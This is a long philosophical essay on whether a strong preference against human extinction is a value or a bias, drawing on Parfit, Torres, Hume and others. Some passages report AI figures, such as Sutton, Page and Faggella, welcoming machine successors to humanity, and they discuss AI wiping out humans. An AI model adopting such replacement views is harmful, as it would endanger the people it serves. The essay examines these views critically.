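# Is a strong preference against human extinction a value or a bias?

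## The dispute and the terms it uses

Human extinction means that no human beings exist and none ever will again. For most of Western history hardly anyone asked whether this would be bad, because hardly anyone thought it could happen. Educated people believed that nature was complete and that no species could disappear from it. Christians expected the world to end according to God's plan, with eternal life for believers rather than extinction. By 1800 the naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species, which disproved the first belief, and many educated people gave up the second over the following century. Nuclear weapons then made the question practical, but philosophers were slow to take it up, and a systematic literature on the ethics of extinction is only about twenty years old.

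The puzzle at the centre of that literature is that two people can agree that killing everyone on Earth would be terrible and still disagree about the empty world afterwards. Call them Ana and Ben, both invented. Ana thinks that a world with no people in it is a further evil, and a far larger one than the deaths. Ben is an advocate of the singularity, the predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over the course of events: he wants it to happen and favours bringing it about. He grants that the killing would be terrible. Once it is over, though, he sees nothing left to regret, since nobody is there to miss humanity. He suspects that Ana's additional horror is a bias. Ana replies that she values something and that Ben has failed to notice it. ("Human" here means *Homo sapiens* only. Counting machine descendants as human would change the dispute a good deal.)

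### Peace, 99% and 100%

The standard form of the disagreement comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he held that the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war is "very much greater".

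With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million, who also die if the war kills 100%. If badness is simply the number of deaths, the step from peace to 99% is 99 times bigger than the step from 99% to 100%. For the second step to be the bigger one, as he claimed, extinction has to be bad in some way beyond its deaths, and that additional badness has to outweigh 7.84 billion deaths (7.92 billion less 80 million). This is the extra weight on extinction, meaning how much worse someone ranks extinction than its deaths and suffering alone would explain. Ana and Ben agree about the step from peace to 99% and disagree about the step from 99% to 100%, because that is where the extra weight, if there should be any, applies.

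Parfit gave extinction extra weight because of how much time humanity could have left. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. The 99% war leaves survivors whose descendants might live through the rest of the day. This assumes that the 80 million survivors recover. If they die out within a few generations, the 99% war is a slower extinction, and the difference between it and a war that kills everyone, which Parfit thought enormous, nearly disappears.

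Parfit expected support from two groups. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret all the happiness that extinction prevents. Others see little value in a mere sum and care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would regret the loss of future achievements, which they think would include the highest. Neither group has to care about the human species as such, and a utilitarian could be content if some other happy creature filled the billion years. So Parfit's argument may not capture what Ana minds, because she may want *people* to be there.

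Estimates of the size of the loss vary widely. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham cites one on which a war that killed everyone would be something like a million times worse than a war that killed 99% of people. He also cites the American judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 "very conservatively" put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. That is less than $100,000 for each of the six billion or so people then alive, which hardly accounts for their deaths, let alone for a billion years without people afterwards.

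### Three positions on an empty world

The philosopher Émile Torres, who has written a history of the subject, distinguishes two meanings of "human extinction". Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including the deaths and suffering it involves. Being extinct is the later state when no humans exist. Similarly, a patient may dread the pain of dying but feel calm about being dead, or may dread both.

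An imaginary case separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Everyone alive freely decides not to have children and lives a long, contented life, and the last person dies peacefully in old age. The process does almost no harm, so the remaining question is whether anything about the outcome is still bad.

On what Torres calls the equivalence view, how bad extinction is depends entirely on how bad the process of going extinct is. Jan Narveson, an unusual kind of utilitarian, argued in the 1960s that there is nothing bad about people choosing to have no children, even if the species ends as a result, and that nobody therefore has a duty to keep the species going. Torres holds a qualified version of the view. A violent extinction would still be very bad on this view, because a catastrophe that kills everyone has the highest possible death toll. It may also bring a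 kind of suffering that lesser disasters do not, since the last generation could not take comfort in knowing that the world would go on.

People who hold a further-loss view think being extinct is bad in itself, whatever the process of going extinct was like. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick is an early and uncompromising example. He wrote that, from a utilitarian point of view, a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Nobody dies early in that case, so the crime consists entirely in people never living. Parfit instead credits him with the claim that the destruction of mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. Sidgwick made the remark in passing, while explaining that one person may innocently stay celibate because enough other people want children to keep the population up. He also made it conditional on human happiness being superior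 to that of other animals, as most people believe.

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue. David Benatar, their best-known living representative, starts from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. For people who exist, pleasure is good and pain is bad. Where nobody exists, the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because it deprives no one. Benatar accepts only "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and rejects "killing-extinction".

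A world without humanity could be "better" than one with people without being "good". A reader made this point in a comment on *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous that carried Torres's call for survey responses. One survey item was the claim that a world without humanity would be "good". This could mean good in itself or merely better than a world with people, and someone might accept only the second.

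A graph can show how the views differ, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the badness of the outcome on the vertical axis. For nearly everyone, the line rises until the last person dies. At that point it goes flat for the equivalence theorist, drops for the pro-extinctionist, and jumps for the further-loss theorist, though Parfit's jump would be too large to fit on the page.

Ana holds a further-loss view. Ben, as described so far, holds the equivalence view. But if he hopes for a successor, a non-human mind that would take humanity's place, and thinks the exchange would be an improvement, he is a pro-extinctionist about *Homo sapiens*. Using these terms does not commit anyone to Torres's own conclusions. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) disputes Torres's argument about extinction by artificial superintelligence at several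 points but agrees that the topic is relevant.

### The charge of bias and the defence of value

Those who call Ana's preference a bias argue that she gives extinction extra weight because she is attached to her own kind, she is used to a world with people in it, and evolution shaped her to want descendants, not because anything about an empty world is bad. If she corrected for those influences, they argue, she would rank extinction only by the deaths and suffering it involves.

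The defence is that Ana is responding to a real loss. If people, friendships and discoveries are worth having now, a future without any of them is worse than one with them, and caring about that is no odder than caring whether a friend lives. Every attitude has some cause, so identifying the cause of this one does not by itself show that it is mistaken.

A commenter at Daily Nous called the view that humanity's mere existence outranks every other state of affairs "absurdly preposterous", and preferred to think that people who profess it are lying or speaking loosely. That is a fair criticism of an absolute priority, but Ana claims only a large weight, which a larger one can override. Many philosophers, by contrast, take the badness of extinction for granted and move straight on to how to avoid it, as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’*. This unexamined agreement is weak evidence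 that the preference is a value, and it isn't evidence of a bias either.

Mantella (2026) treats the arguments more patiently but doubts that extinction deserves its place as the "ultimate evil". Drawing on Torres's history, the article reviews four attempts to give the terror of annihilation a rational basis. They appeal to the loss beyond the deaths, the unfinished business of humanity (such as a complete science or world peace), the cosmic significance of the species, and the suffering of the last generations. Ben can fully accept the last argument, because that suffering is part of going extinct, but Ana needs at least one of the other three.

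Of the four terms this report relies on most, "bias" is the easiest to misread. A bias is a systematic departure from a standard that a judgement ought to meet. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased because it should show the true weight. A liking for coffee is not biased, since no standard sets how much a person ought to like it. Whether Ana's preference is more like the scale or the coffee depends on what standard, if any, applies to it, so anyone who calls it a bias has to name one. Philosophers also use the word more loosely. Parfit uses "bias in one's own favour" for the special concern people have for their own interests, and he claims that several other patterns of concern are no less rational. In that sense "bias" only describes a pattern of concern, and it would take a further argument to show that the pattern is a mistake.

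Something has final value for a person who values it for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Parfit's examples are an artist, a gardener and a carpenter, each of whom may want above all to make a creation as good as possible, even if this makes them less happy. He also mentions the painter Turner, who wanted his pictures to hang together in a gallery of their own. More than a century after his death they did not, and although he could no longer mind, his wish seems perfectly intelligible. So Ben cannot dismiss Ana's preference merely because she will not be around to see the empty world. He can reply, though, that Turner's gallery would have had visitors, unlike the empty world.

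Reasons also differ in whom they apply to. An impartial reason applies to everyone, as any passer-by has reason to help a drowning child. A partial reason depends on one's own relation to the thing valued, as a father has a reason to sit through his daughter's school play that a stranger lacks. The father is not making an error, so showing that Ana's preference rests on partial reasons would not prove that it is a bias, unless the proper standard here is an impartial one.

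Philosophers disagree about how far ethics should demand impartiality. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, identifies the common thread of Parfit's book as the claim that our reasons for acting should become more impersonal, and notes that Parfit openly aims to change what people believe. Those who reject this change can keep their partial concerns. Concern for humanity is also an unusual kind of partial concern. Most partial reasons differ from person to person, as parents' reasons to favor their own children do, but everyone now arguing about human extinction is human. If belonging to humanity gives one of them a reason to want it to continue, it gives the others the same reason, though a visitor from another planet would not share it.

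### What hangs on the answer

We may give weight to a value when making decisions, but we should correct a bias, and with extinction this difference can change which option we choose. Suppose a fund can pay for one of two programmes. Arms control would cut the chance of a war that kills 99% of people by one percentage point. Pandemic defence would cut the chance of a plague that kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point. Counting deaths alone, arms control prevents about 79 million in expectation (1% of 7.92 billion) and pandemic defence 8 million (0.1% of 8 billion), so Ben funds arms control. Ana funds pandemic defence if the extra weight she gives extinction is worth more than about 71 billion deaths, a small number compared with how many people could live in Parfit's billion years.

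If Ana's extra weight is a bias, she has mistakenly given up about 71 million expected lives. If it reflects a real value, Ben has left the entire human future badly protected because he counted only people who are already alive. Either of them could be wrong, so it would be unfair to question only Ana's preference.

These judgements affect where people put their money and careers. Effective altruists, who try to direct resources to where they do the most good, put much of their effort into preventing extinction, for instance by working on pandemics and AI. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on the movement's own forum, raises the fear that the human race *ought* to go extinct and that people who fight extinction are causing astronomical harm. On that view, Ana's extra weight would count in the wrong direction, as well as being the wrong size.

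To judge between Ana and Ben, we need to state the preference exactly and say what would make it a bias. We can then test her concern and his indifference in the same way, checking each for known errors of judgement, attachment to the status quo, and origins that discredit it. Even if her concern passes, Ana also needs a positive case for it, based either on the welfare of future people or on the worth of humanity for its own sake. We need to test that case again for a future in which machines succeed humans, instead of one in which the world is left empty. We can then ask whether Ben can consistently advocate the singularity and not mind catastrophe.

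## Stating the preference precisely enough to test it

The sentence "I oppose human extinction" is too vague to test. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls it meaningless until the speaker says what "human extinction" means and whether the bad part is going extinct or being extinct. "Meaningless" is a little too strong, since nearly everyone who says the sentence would object to a plague that killed everybody, but the sentence does leave open most of what Ana and Ben disagree about. To test the preference, we need to know its object (which event the person minds, and who counts as human), its strength (how large the extra weight is) and its ground (whether the person values humanity for its own sake or for what it brings).

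### Which event, and who counts as human

Humans will almost certainly die out eventually, so in practice people who oppose extinction want it to happen later. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) refers to "premature" extinction. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years to go. Ana might be horrified by extinction this century and feel very little about extinction in the year 200,000.

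The event should also kill only humans. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, lists every other species among the losses as well as the human population. Someone appalled by that might be thinking mainly of the other species, so their reaction might not reflect a preference against human extinction.

Who counts as human is harder to settle. On the biological definition, *Homo sapiens* is extinct when its last member dies, as with the dodo. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include a machine. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. (A being's moral status is how much its interests count for its own sake.)

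In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns tests definitions like these on four cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every person leads a wretched life. In the fourth, uploaded minds or conscious machines replace people. She concludes that humanity has ended in all four cases, and she defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing.

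The table shows whether humanity is extinct in each case under each definition. Bostrom's definition and that of Greaves and MacAskill differ in a further case, where the machines are intelligent but feel nothing, assuming that a being without feelings lacks a moral status comparable to ours.

| Case | *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | *Homo sapiens* plus descendants of comparable moral status | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
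|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two survivors who cannot rebuild | No | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone loses the ability to reason | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone lives a wretched life | No | No | No | Yes |
| Conscious machines replace people | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Machines that feel nothing replace people | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An outcome marked "no" in the table can still be bad. Bostrom, for instance, regards a small population scraping out a miserable existence as an existential catastrophe, even though, by his definition, humanity has survived.

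Finneron-Burns argues that her definition reflects what many people care about, and she may be right, but it is awkward for testing. It implies that a planet with eight billion miserable people has no humanity left, which is far from the word's usual meaning. It also builds one reason for minding extinction into the definition. If humanity flourishes by definition, then someone who says its end would be bad has said little more than that flourishing is good. It is cleaner to define human extinction as Ana does, as the end of *Homo sapiens*, and to treat reason, culture and flourishing as possible reasons for minding it.

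People who define human extinction differently can endorse the same statement but want opposite outcomes. Ana and someone who shares Bostrom's definition could sign the same petition against human extinction. If intelligent machines then replaced everyone, Ana would think the petition had failed, while the other signer could think it had succeeded. Torres argues that such disagreements are common because many of the most vocal opponents of extinction are transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human biology and create a "posthuman" species. Torres predicts that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans, and therefore classes transhumanists as pro-extinctionists. But a transhumanist who expects both species to live side by side can want posthumans without wanting humans to die out.

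People who seem to disagree can also have the same preference. Ben says that human extinction would be no loss if superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human level) followed. Someone using Bostrom's definition says that we must prevent human extinction, but counts the superintelligence as part of humanity. The two might rank every possible future in the same order.

### How strong Ana's preference is

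Suppose Ana can remove either a 1% chance of human extinction or a 5% chance of a disaster that kills 99% of people, after which the survivors recover fully. She is indifferent between the two.

The natural baseline is expected deaths: 80 million for a 1% chance of extinction, and 396 million for a 5% chance of the 99% disaster. If Ana cared only about deaths, she would be indifferent when the chance of the 99% disaster was about 1.01%, because that also comes to 80 million. Her figure is about five times higher. Writing W for how bad she ranks extinction, measured in deaths:

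1% × W = 5% × 7.92 billion, so W = 39.6 billion.

Extinction kills eight billion people, and Ana treats it as though it killed 39.6 billion. Her extra weight is the difference, 31.6 billion deaths.

With this weight, Ana agrees with Parfit about which step is bigger, since the last 1% of deaths now matters four times as much as the first 99%. The weight is still modest by the standards of this literature. It is well below the roughly 71 billion at which pandemic defence overtook arms control, so Ana would fund arms control, as Ben would.

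Her weight would still matter for small risks. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, one published safety bound for the collider implied at most 120 expected deaths over ten years. With six billion people then alive, that is a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone, and by far the most likely outcome was no deaths. Ana would treat the same risk as nearly 600 expected deaths.

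The figure of five depends on Ana taking the question as stated. If she thinks the survivors have a 10% chance of dying out, the 99% disaster carries some extinction risk too, and the same answer implies a weight of about nine instead of five. Suffering can also distort the figure, since the extra weight is supposed to exclude it. Ana may count the last generation's despair against extinction, or the grief of the 80 million survivors against the 99% disaster. She should imagine both disasters striking without warning and try to set the grief aside, though this is hard.

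The calculation also assumes that Ana multiplies badness by probability, so that the value of an option is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill start from the same assumption and argue that their conclusion holds without it, but Ana's figure depends on it. Perhaps she just finds any chance of extinction alarming and hardly distinguishes 1% from 3%. We can check by repeating the question with 0.2% against 1%, and again with 10% against 50%. If she is indifferent each time, the ratio of five probably reflects how bad she thinks extinction is. If the ratio changes, some of it comes from how she handles probabilities.

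Ana's spending on preventing extinction may be an unreliable measure of how much she minds it. In a model by the economists Growiec and Prettner (*The Paradox of Doom*, 2025), people who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, because they are less likely to be around to enjoy delayed returns. This reduces their incentive to invest in prevention, so someone could spend less on stopping extinction while minding it as much as ever. Ana's choice avoids this problem as long as both risks fall in the same period.

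### What Ana values humanity for

The size of Ana's weight is a clue to the reason for it. In the smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate, people stay on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century, or 100 trillion in total. If Ana counted each of those lives as equal to one death, her weight would be around 12,500, not five. So she either discounts those lives steeply, doubts that anyone will live them, or isn't mainly concerned with the number of future lives.

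We can better identify the reason for Ana's preference by changing what follows extinction and asking her again. Suppose everyone dies, but conscious machines take over, and they are happy and very good at science and music. If Ana valued humanity only for the happiness, discoveries and art it brings, her extra weight should vanish and her answer should fall from 5% to about 1%. If she still says 5%, the machines supply nothing that she gave extra weight to. If she says 3%, her total weight is 23.8 billion deaths, of which 15.8 billion is extra. That is half her original extra weight, so about half of the original was for things that machines could supply, and the rest was for humans in particular.

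Finneron-Burns points out that anyone who wants intelligence and culture to continue specifically in human bodies has to say why the bodies matter. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that it matters to us that humans write the symphonies, though it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. This reason would rest on partiality toward humans, and whether that partiality amounts to prejudice against machines is a separate question.

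Another case, from the philosopher Johann Frick, tests whether Ana cares about the survival of the species or about continuity between generations. In it, *Homo sapiens* survives, but each generation starts from scratch and never learns that the previous one existed. If Ana would give up nearly as much to prevent this as to prevent extinction, she mostly values people inheriting things from one another and adding to them.

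### What Ben is indifferent to

Some influential people hold views close to Ben's. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), said in an interview for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), "Biological extinction, that's not the point," because our understanding and consciousness could go on without "meat humans". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites Google cofounder Larry Page, who reportedly argued at a birthday party in 2015 that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who thinks the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind.

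Ben's own position has a tension in it. He said earlier that an empty world is nothing to regret because nobody is there to miss humanity. If so, extinction is no further loss whether or not superintelligence follows, and his "if" does no work. If he really does need the superintelligence, then he thinks extinction without it would lose something, and he holds a further-loss view of his own. These questions would show which it is:

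1. Superintelligence kills everyone painlessly tonight and then thrives. Is that bad? If Ben says yes, he minds the deaths.
2. Everyone peacefully chooses childlessness, as in the earlier case, and superintelligence thrives. Is anything lost? If he says no, he is indifferent to the loss of the human species.
3. Humanity ends in the same peaceful way, but there are no machines, and nothing ever thinks or feels again. Is anything lost now? If he says no, he is indifferent to the empty state as well.
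4. Superintelligence follows, but it feels nothing. Does it still make up for the loss of humanity?
5. Humans and superintelligence both flourish, indefinitely. Is this better than superintelligence alone, worse, or just as good? If he says worse, he isn't indifferent to human extinction at all. He wants it.

The fourth question has many variants, because "superintelligence" covers a wide range of possible minds. In discussing whether to accept AIs as successors, the essay *Should The Future Be Human?* considers whether they would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals rather than something like a hive mind, and whether they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Science alone is a weak requirement, because even a paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, would study physics to make more of them.

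If Ben minds the deaths in the first case but finds no loss in the second or third, he holds the equivalence view, which doesn't depend on his enthusiasm for superintelligence. If he also minds the empty world in the third case, he agrees with Ana about the deaths and the emptiness, and they disagree only about whether machines can replace humanity. Sutton's remark about consciousness going on suggests a view like this.

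### Confusing the empty world with the deaths, or with one's own death

One can easily answer a question about killing by giving a view about species instead. In a 2015 talk, as Jacobin reports, Sutton supposed that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, and then asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Someone could answer "not so bad" and still be appalled by the killing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a later exchange in which an interviewer asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Perhaps he is right, but murder is wrong for reasons other than its effect on DNA, so his reply doesn't address the killing.

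Ana can make the opposite mistake by picturing burning cities and attributing her horror to the emptiness afterwards. The childless ending can test for this. If the emptiness accounts for her extra weight of 31.6 billion deaths, she should value removing a 1% chance of the childless ending as much as removing about a 4% chance of the 99% disaster. If she says 0.5% instead of 4%, most of the apparent extra weight came from how humanity ends.

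She might also be afraid of dying herself. In the model of Growiec and Prettner, a person faces a risk m of dying individually in each period and a risk M that humanity goes extinct. The weight that a purely selfish person gives to enjoyment t periods from now is the chance of still being alive to have it:

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t.

Swapping m and M doesn't change a person's chance of survival. With an individual risk of 1% and an extinction risk of 0.2%, the chance of surviving one period is 98.8%, and reversing the two risks gives the same result. A selfish person therefore fears extinction exactly as much as an equally likely fatal heart attack. Ana can ask herself whether she would exchange a 1% risk of extinction for a 1% risk that she alone dies. If she is indifferent, she has no view about the species. Ben can ask himself the same question, since he may be calm about extinction only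 because he is calm about his own death.

Concern for one's family is harder to tell apart from concern for humanity. When Growiec and Prettner give the person a stake in a whole dynasty, and births exactly replace deaths, only the extinction risk affects the calculation, because the dynasty can continue after the person's own death but not after extinction. A devoted parent could therefore dread extinction far more than her own death while caring only about her own descendants. To rule this out, Ana can imagine that both disasters would happen three centuries from now, after her family line has ended. If she still considers a 1% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of the 99% disaster equally bad, neither fear for herself nor concern for her descendants explains her answer.

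## What would make it a bias and not a value

Suppose Ana works through these checks and her extra weight on extinction still comes to 31.6 billion deaths. Ben now knows exactly what he is calling a bias, but he hasn't named the standard it departs from. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, also requires a standard, because he takes an objectionable bias to involve a systematic departure from an objective one.

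A bias has to be systematic. If Ana overrates the danger of one asteroid because she misread a newspaper, she has made a mistake, but it is a bias only if she keeps erring in the same direction. In *Bias*, Kelly distinguishes the critical sense of the word from a neutral one, as when we call a coin biased. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the neutral sense. Ben means the word as a criticism, so he and Ana don't need to settle that dispute.

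Ana and Ben will find it harder to set aside another of Kelly's themes, that whom we call biased on a topic depends on our own view of it. Ben thinks an empty world is no loss and Ana thinks it is an enormous one, so each sees the other's judgement as off in a consistent direction. If that is all they mean by "bias", calling each other biased only restates their disagreement. To show that Ana is biased, Ben needs a standard that she has reason to accept even while she disagrees with him about the empty world. He might appeal to the accuracy of the beliefs behind her preference, to what she would want after informed reflection, or to moral facts, if there are any.

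### Accuracy of the beliefs

The accuracy standard is the least controversial, and Hume thought it was the only one reason could supply. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that a passion doesn't represent anything. Being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so anger can't be true or false, and it can't contradict reason. He thought we may call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if the person acting on it chooses means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he added, strictly speaking the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. For example, Hume may want a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but he stops wanting it once someone convinces him that it doesn't.

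We can look for the same effect in Ana. Suppose she believes that humans are the only intelligent life in the galaxy, and astronomers then find a thousand other civilisations. She used to say that a 5% chance of the 99% disaster was as bad as a 1% chance of extinction, and now she says 2.5%. Her total weight has halved, from 39.6 to 19.8 billion deaths. Eight billion of that is the deaths themselves, so her extra weight has fallen from 31.6 billion to 11.8 billion. The difference of 19.8 billion rested on a false belief about the galaxy.

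This would show that part of the weight Ana gives to extinction was mistaken. To show that it was biased, Ben would also need to show that her mistakes consistently make extinction look worse. For example, she might overestimate how unusual humanity is, how long it would otherwise last and how badly survivors of a disaster would cope.

Hume's other case is choosing bad means to an end. Ana does this if she tries to prevent extinction by spending her savings on a bunker that couldn't sustain a population. Learning this should change how she spends her money, but not how much weight she gives to avoiding extinction.

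Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". Ben can quote this in his own defence but not against Ana, because her preference is no more contrary to reason than his. Hume wasn't recommending the preference he described. He traced moral judgements to sentiment, and someone who puts a finger ahead of the world can still appal everyone else.

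Hume also warned that people mistake calm passions for reason, because neither produces much feeling. His examples of calm passions include benevolence and the love of life. Ben's composure about extinction is no evidence that he has reasoned better, though it may make him look like the more rational of the two. He may have a different passion, or a weaker one.

### Informed reflection

Ana's values might conflict with each other even if all her beliefs are true. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls coined the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state we reach by adjusting our general principles and our judgements about particular cases until they agree. Neither automatically takes priority, so we may have to drop a principle that looked obvious because it conflicts with too many judgements we can't give up.

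Ana could start with the case in which humanity ends because everyone peacefully chooses not to have children. She thinks a great deal is lost, but she is also drawn to the principle that nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone, and she can't keep both. So she looks at other cases. She regrets the disappearance of languages, even where the last speakers happily switched to another and nobody suffered, which gives her a reason to drop the principle. If she found no other case where she regretted a loss that harmed no one, her judgement about extinction would look more like an isolated reaction, and she might give less weight to preventing extinction.

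Ben may also be indifferent to the languages, keep the principle, and reach a different equilibrium. The method doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

Ideal-adviser theories replace this process with an imagined person. In Peter Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie is dehydrated and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew everything about his condition and reasoned without error would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Railton holds that what such an adviser would want for a person determines that person's good. Ana's adviser would know how each possible future turns out and what causes her horror at extinction. If that adviser would still put an extra weight of 31.6 billion deaths on extinction, the weight is a value by this standard. If she would put only 10 billion on it, the other 21.6 billion is an error.

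The relevant question is how much the adviser would give up to prevent extinction, not how much she would want Ana to worry about it. If fear of extinction is ruining Ana's sleep, the adviser may want her to mind it less, just as a doctor may want a patient to stop thinking about a tumour that is as bad as the patient believes. The adviser may also no longer be Ana. Someone who vividly understood every pleasure and atrocity in history might care about very little, and it isn't clear why Ana should defer to her.

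Both versions allow people to be wrong about their own values even if there are no moral facts beyond those values. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, illustrates this with a view on which someone has a reason to do something if she would judge that she has it in reflective equilibrium. On this view, Ana may have a reason she doesn't recognise, or lack one she is sure of. Street still classes the view as antirealist because the rest of Ana's own outlook makes the judgement true.

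Even if value depends on people valuing things, Ana can regret the prospect of a world without people. She exists now, and her values can cover times when she doesn't, as Turner's wish for his pictures did. Ben might argue that such a world would contain nothing good or bad, and so nothing to regret, but this confuses the world Ana judges from with the world she is judging.

### Moral facts, if there are any

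Street defines a realist about value as someone who holds that at least some evaluative truths are independent of all our evaluative attitudes, which include desires, approval and judgements about what is good. Her example is Hitler's moral depravity. His depravity depends on his attitudes in one way, because he wouldn't have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists think that, given what he did value, his depravity doesn't depend on what he or anyone else thinks of it, now or after reflection.

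If moral realism is true, either Ana or Ben could be mistaken in a stronger sense. If an empty world is in fact far worse than one with people in it, then Ben is mistaken even if all his factual beliefs are accurate and he would stay indifferent after a lifetime of reflection. If nothing can be bad without being bad for someone, then Ana's extra weight is mistaken in the same way. The moral facts might also be permissive. Humans might be allowed, but not required, to give special weight to humanity, just as a father may care more about his own daughter's play than a stranger does. In that case, neither Ana nor Ben is making a mistake.

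Philosophers often test this kind of charge on Parfit's case of Future Tuesday Indifference. A man cares about pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and knows the agony will hurt. Realists tend to think he is irrational anyway, and that a theory that can't count him as irrational is mistaken.

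Street has defended the man against the charge that his preference must be irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts her point that if his preferences change at midnight, so that he cares about the pain once Tuesday arrives, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. Some of our sense that he is irrational may come from that conflict and not from the indifference itself. The post argues for a different interpretation of the case from the two she considers.

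This man's preference looks bad because it depends on the name of a day, which makes no difference to how pain feels. Ana's jump at the last death looks less arbitrary, because after that death nobody can rebuild anything. Ben distinguishes between people who exist and people who never will, which many philosophers consider important. So anyone who calls Ana or Ben mistaken by a moral standard needs an argument about extinction in particular.

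Some philosophers look for a position between the realist and the Humean. According to Schwartz and Velasco (2019), constructivists think that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true, while realists usually think that such claims are true independently of those commitments. In Street's constructivism, what people have reason to do can vary with their values, so even a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people if his values supported it. Christine Korsgaard thinks that reasoning about what to do commits everyone to certain values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she argues that when we choose an end after reflection, we treat our choosing as giving the end its worth. She concludes that we have to value the capacity to choose, which she calls "humanity", and that consistency requires us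 to value it in all rational beings, since they all have it.

This argument doesn't prove Ana right. Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean rational capacity, which a machine could also have. Valuing rational beings also isn't obviously the same as wanting there to be more of them, so the childless ending may not violate anything. If the argument works, killing everyone would be wrong whatever the killers value, including in the future Ben hopes for.

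Rawls thought that appeals to independent moral truth can end in stalemate, because each side can claim the only true view and accuse the other of being blind to it. If Ben says that the weight Ana gives to avoiding extinction departs from the moral facts, he still has to give her a reason to believe he is right about those facts.

### What Ana's choices can't reveal

Watching what Ana does isn't enough to find out what she values. Engineers who want machines to serve human preferences have tried a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes a person's behaviour and infers what the person is trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person values when that person may be irrational, and argued that a preference for simple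 explanations doesn't help.

They describe a person by two parts. The reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, showing how much the person values it. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The behaviour itself is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if

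p(R) = π.

The argument opens with a theorem that any behaviour is compatible with every possible set of values. For any policy π and reward function R, a planner p that ignores its input and always outputs π gives p(R) = π. More observation can't help, because π already covers every situation, including those the person never meets. Building on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the potential loss is large, since whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

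A planner that ignores its input looks like cheating, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor: among explanations that fit, prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. They then consider some absurd pairs that fit any policy π:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just outputs π.
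- The person values doing exactly what π prescribes (a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other), and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward function, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any compatible pair already contains the policy, since applying p to R produces it. And from the policy, a few short instructions are enough to build each of the absurd pairs. So, for every compatible pair,

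K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant in any reasonable programming language. No sensible explanation can be much simpler than the absurd ones.

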